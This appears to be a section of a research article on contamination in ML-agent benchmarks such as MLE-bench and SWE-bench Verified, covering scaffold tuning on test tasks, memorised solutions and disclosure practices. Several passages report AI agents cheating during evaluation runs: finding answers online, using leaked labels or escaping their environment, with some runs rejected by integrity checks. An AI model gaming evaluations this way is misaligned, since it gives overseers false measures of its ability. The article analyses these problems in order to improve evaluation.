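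The split Yang and colleagues used is not ideal for this calculation because every test competition has a larger dataset than every training competition in its category. A random split would avoid that difference.

### Tuning scaffolds on the test tasks

Developers can fit the scaffold to the benchmark without changing the model. They might try a new prompt or search method, run it on MLE-bench, and keep it if the medal rate rises.

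Some of the resulting gain is luck. If ten versions are equally good and their medal rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, as GPT-4o's did, the highest of the ten scores will average about 4.6 points above the versions' true level. Running the chosen version again removes this advantage, but any gain from an instruction that happens to suit these 75 competitions would disappear only on new tasks.

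*How Much of a Harness* reports that published comparisons rarely use more than three runs, and that the reported gains can be smaller than the variation between runs. It also gives some evidence that tuning has not given specialized scaffolds a large advantage. The paper compares Malena with four published scaffolds on 30 MLE-bench competitions, using the same models, hardware and time limits. With the strongest models, Malena matched or beat all four. The same was true on NatureBench, a newer set of scientific research tasks with fewer published results to tune against.

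The paper also cites a software engineering study whose results are consistent with this. The study found no statistically significant improvement on the SWE-bench benchmark across 35 releases of coding scaffolds run with a fixed model.

These comparisons can only detect differences in tuning. The researchers designed Malena by testing variants on MLE-bench tasks, so its scores may be inflated in the same way as its competitors' scores. A scaffold's developers could measure this inflation by freezing the code and running it on competitions they had never used.

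### Finding solutions during a run

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use the term "acquired" contamination for answers that an agent obtains during the evaluation. The agent may find them in files left in its environment, search for them online, or break out of the environment to reach them. A training cutoff doesn't prevent this, because even a competition held last month may have solutions online. A benchmark's creators can't rule it out in advance either, since it depends on what the agent does in each run. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to read the agent's logs and report acquired contamination for each run.

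In the Praxist study, Claude Code's scores were accepted in 70 of 75 competitions after a screen for "severe-cheating violations". The other five had no score and counted as failures. "Severe cheating" could cover, for example, copying a solution from the web or using leaked labels, so these five are not confirmed cases of online lookup.

Those five competitions could account for Praxist's entire lead, since Claude Code won 55 medals and Praxist won 60. If Claude Code had legitimately won medals in all five, the two agents would have tied at 80.0%.

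Li and colleagues ran a separate check on Praxist's attempts and rejected 90,423 of them, 85,960 under the check's integrity policy. Because Praxist's agents build on earlier work, the check also excluded attempts that descended from a contaminated one. In nine competitions the check removed the best result, and the researchers substituted a clean submission. Five of the substitutes still won gold, two fell to silver and two won no medal. Without the check, Praxist would have had medals in 62 competitions, or 82.7% of them.

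The check therefore lowered the medal rate by 2.7 points. That drop is not an estimate of how much online lookup inflates scores, because the rejected attempts may have broken other rules and Praxist had many clean attempts to replace them. Claude Code had no replacements for its five unscored competitions, so the two checks didn't treat the agents equally.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on how strongly a planted answer can affect a score. Three fairly small models answered 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. In one condition, they could find a source that stated the correct answer. In another, the same source stated a wrong answer. Their success rates were 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer. This difference includes any harm from the wrong answer, and the experiment doesn't measure how often agents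 find answers by themselves.

A Kaggle agent would have to turn what it found into working code, so these numbers don't transfer directly, but researchers could use the same design. They could plant the winner's write-up in some runs and, in others, an equally detailed write-up recommending a plausible but useless trick.

### The contrast with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in public software projects. According to Epoch AI's page "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Neither finding shows how many points exposure added to the scores.

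The two problems can reinforce each other. Suppose a test accepts a fix only if a new function has the same name as in the original fix, but the task never mentions that name. A model that fixes the bug independently will usually fail, while one that remembers the original fix can pass. If 10% of tasks had such tests, an agent that didn't remember the original fixes could hardly score above 90%, and gains beyond that would mostly reflect exposure.

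MLE-bench is less vulnerable to this. Its metrics measure how accurate the predictions are, regardless of how the agent produced them, so faulty grading doesn't favour one remembered program over other good ones. A remembered Kaggle strategy also can't serve as the complete answer, whereas a remembered bug fix can, and it may be only a few lines long.

Software tasks can also expose the answer during a run. Angulo and colleagues describe test environments whose version history still contained the commit that fixed the bug, and cite work in which blocking access to later commits lowered scores. Four competitions in MLE-bench, whose data files reveal or nearly reveal the test labels, are the closest equivalent. OpenAI's verdict on SWE-bench Verified is therefore a reason to recheck MLE-bench with current models, but it doesn't show that medal rates are inflated by a similar amount.

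### Comparing two agents built on the same model

Many papers compare scaffolds that use the same language model. *AgentGA*, for example, reports that its agent beat 71.1% of human teams in 16 Kaggle competitions, compared with 57.6% for AIDE, with both running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Using the same model removes differences in what the agents could remember from training, but two systems may still exploit the same exposure differently.

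If each agent's score is the sum of its skill *k* and its benefit from memory *m*, the difference between agents A and B is

(*k*_A − *k*_B) + (*m*_A − *m*_B).

The second term is zero only if both agents benefit equally. They might not, because they make different numbers of attempts. AgentGA ran a median of about 240 scored experiments per competition. A single agent on the same model was allowed 180 but stopped after a median of about 22. At the illustrative 1% chance of recall per draft used earlier, AgentGA would recall the winning trick in 91% of competitions and the single agent in 20%. This calculation assumes that experiments are independent, whereas later ones actually build on earlier ones, but a longer search still gives an agent more chances to benefit from memory.

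A recalled trick also has to improve the score that the agent uses to choose its solution. In one of AgentGA's competitions, the test data came from a later period than the training data, but the agent checked its models on random samples of the training data. Over the generations that led to its final solution, its internal score improved by 10%, while the share of teams it beat fell from 31.5% to 26.0%. Even if the model had remembered how the winners handled the change over time, using that knowledge might not have improved its internal score.

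Kompete-bench allows a rough comparison, since KompeteAI and AIDE both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of human entrants that KompeteAI beat was 15.1 percentage points higher than AIDE's in the older competitions and 10.9 points higher in the recent ones. Taken literally, the 4.2-point difference would be KompeteAI's additional benefit from memory. But KompeteAI's score was 1.5 times AIDE's in the older competitions and 4.5 times AIDE's in the recent ones, so the direction of the effect depends on whether the scores are compared by difference or by ratio.

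Exposure can also hide real differences in ability. In Luo and Peng's experiment, the larger of two Qwen models scored 5.0 points higher when neither had access to planted answers. When both had access to the correct answer, the larger model scored 0.6 points lower, a gap too small to show that the order had reversed.

### What developers disclose

Some studies disclose a lot. Yang and colleagues list every training and test competition and explain how they chose them. The Praxist paper gives the selection rule, the hardware, the time limits, the number of rejected attempts and the outcome of its integrity check for each task.

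Such detail seems to be uncommon elsewhere. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents: 21 released by seven organizations and 20 papers about evaluations. Only 13% reported the elicitation budget, roughly the effort spent getting the best performance from the model. None addressed all five types of contamination in the researchers' scheme, which also covers test items, their source documents, later outcomes and closely similar tasks in the training data.

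These percentages are approximate because the coders often disagreed. Their median agreement across the main questions was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement fell below the threshold set in advance on multiple questions, including whether a document addressed acquired contamination.

Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each score, on which "unknown" is a valid answer. For a Kaggle agent, the useful entries would be which competitions were used in reinforcement learning, how many scaffold versions were tried on the test tasks, what internet access the agent had, and how its logs were checked. A scaffold's developers can usually supply the last three, but they may have to write "unknown" for the reinforcement learning entry if they use a company's closed model.
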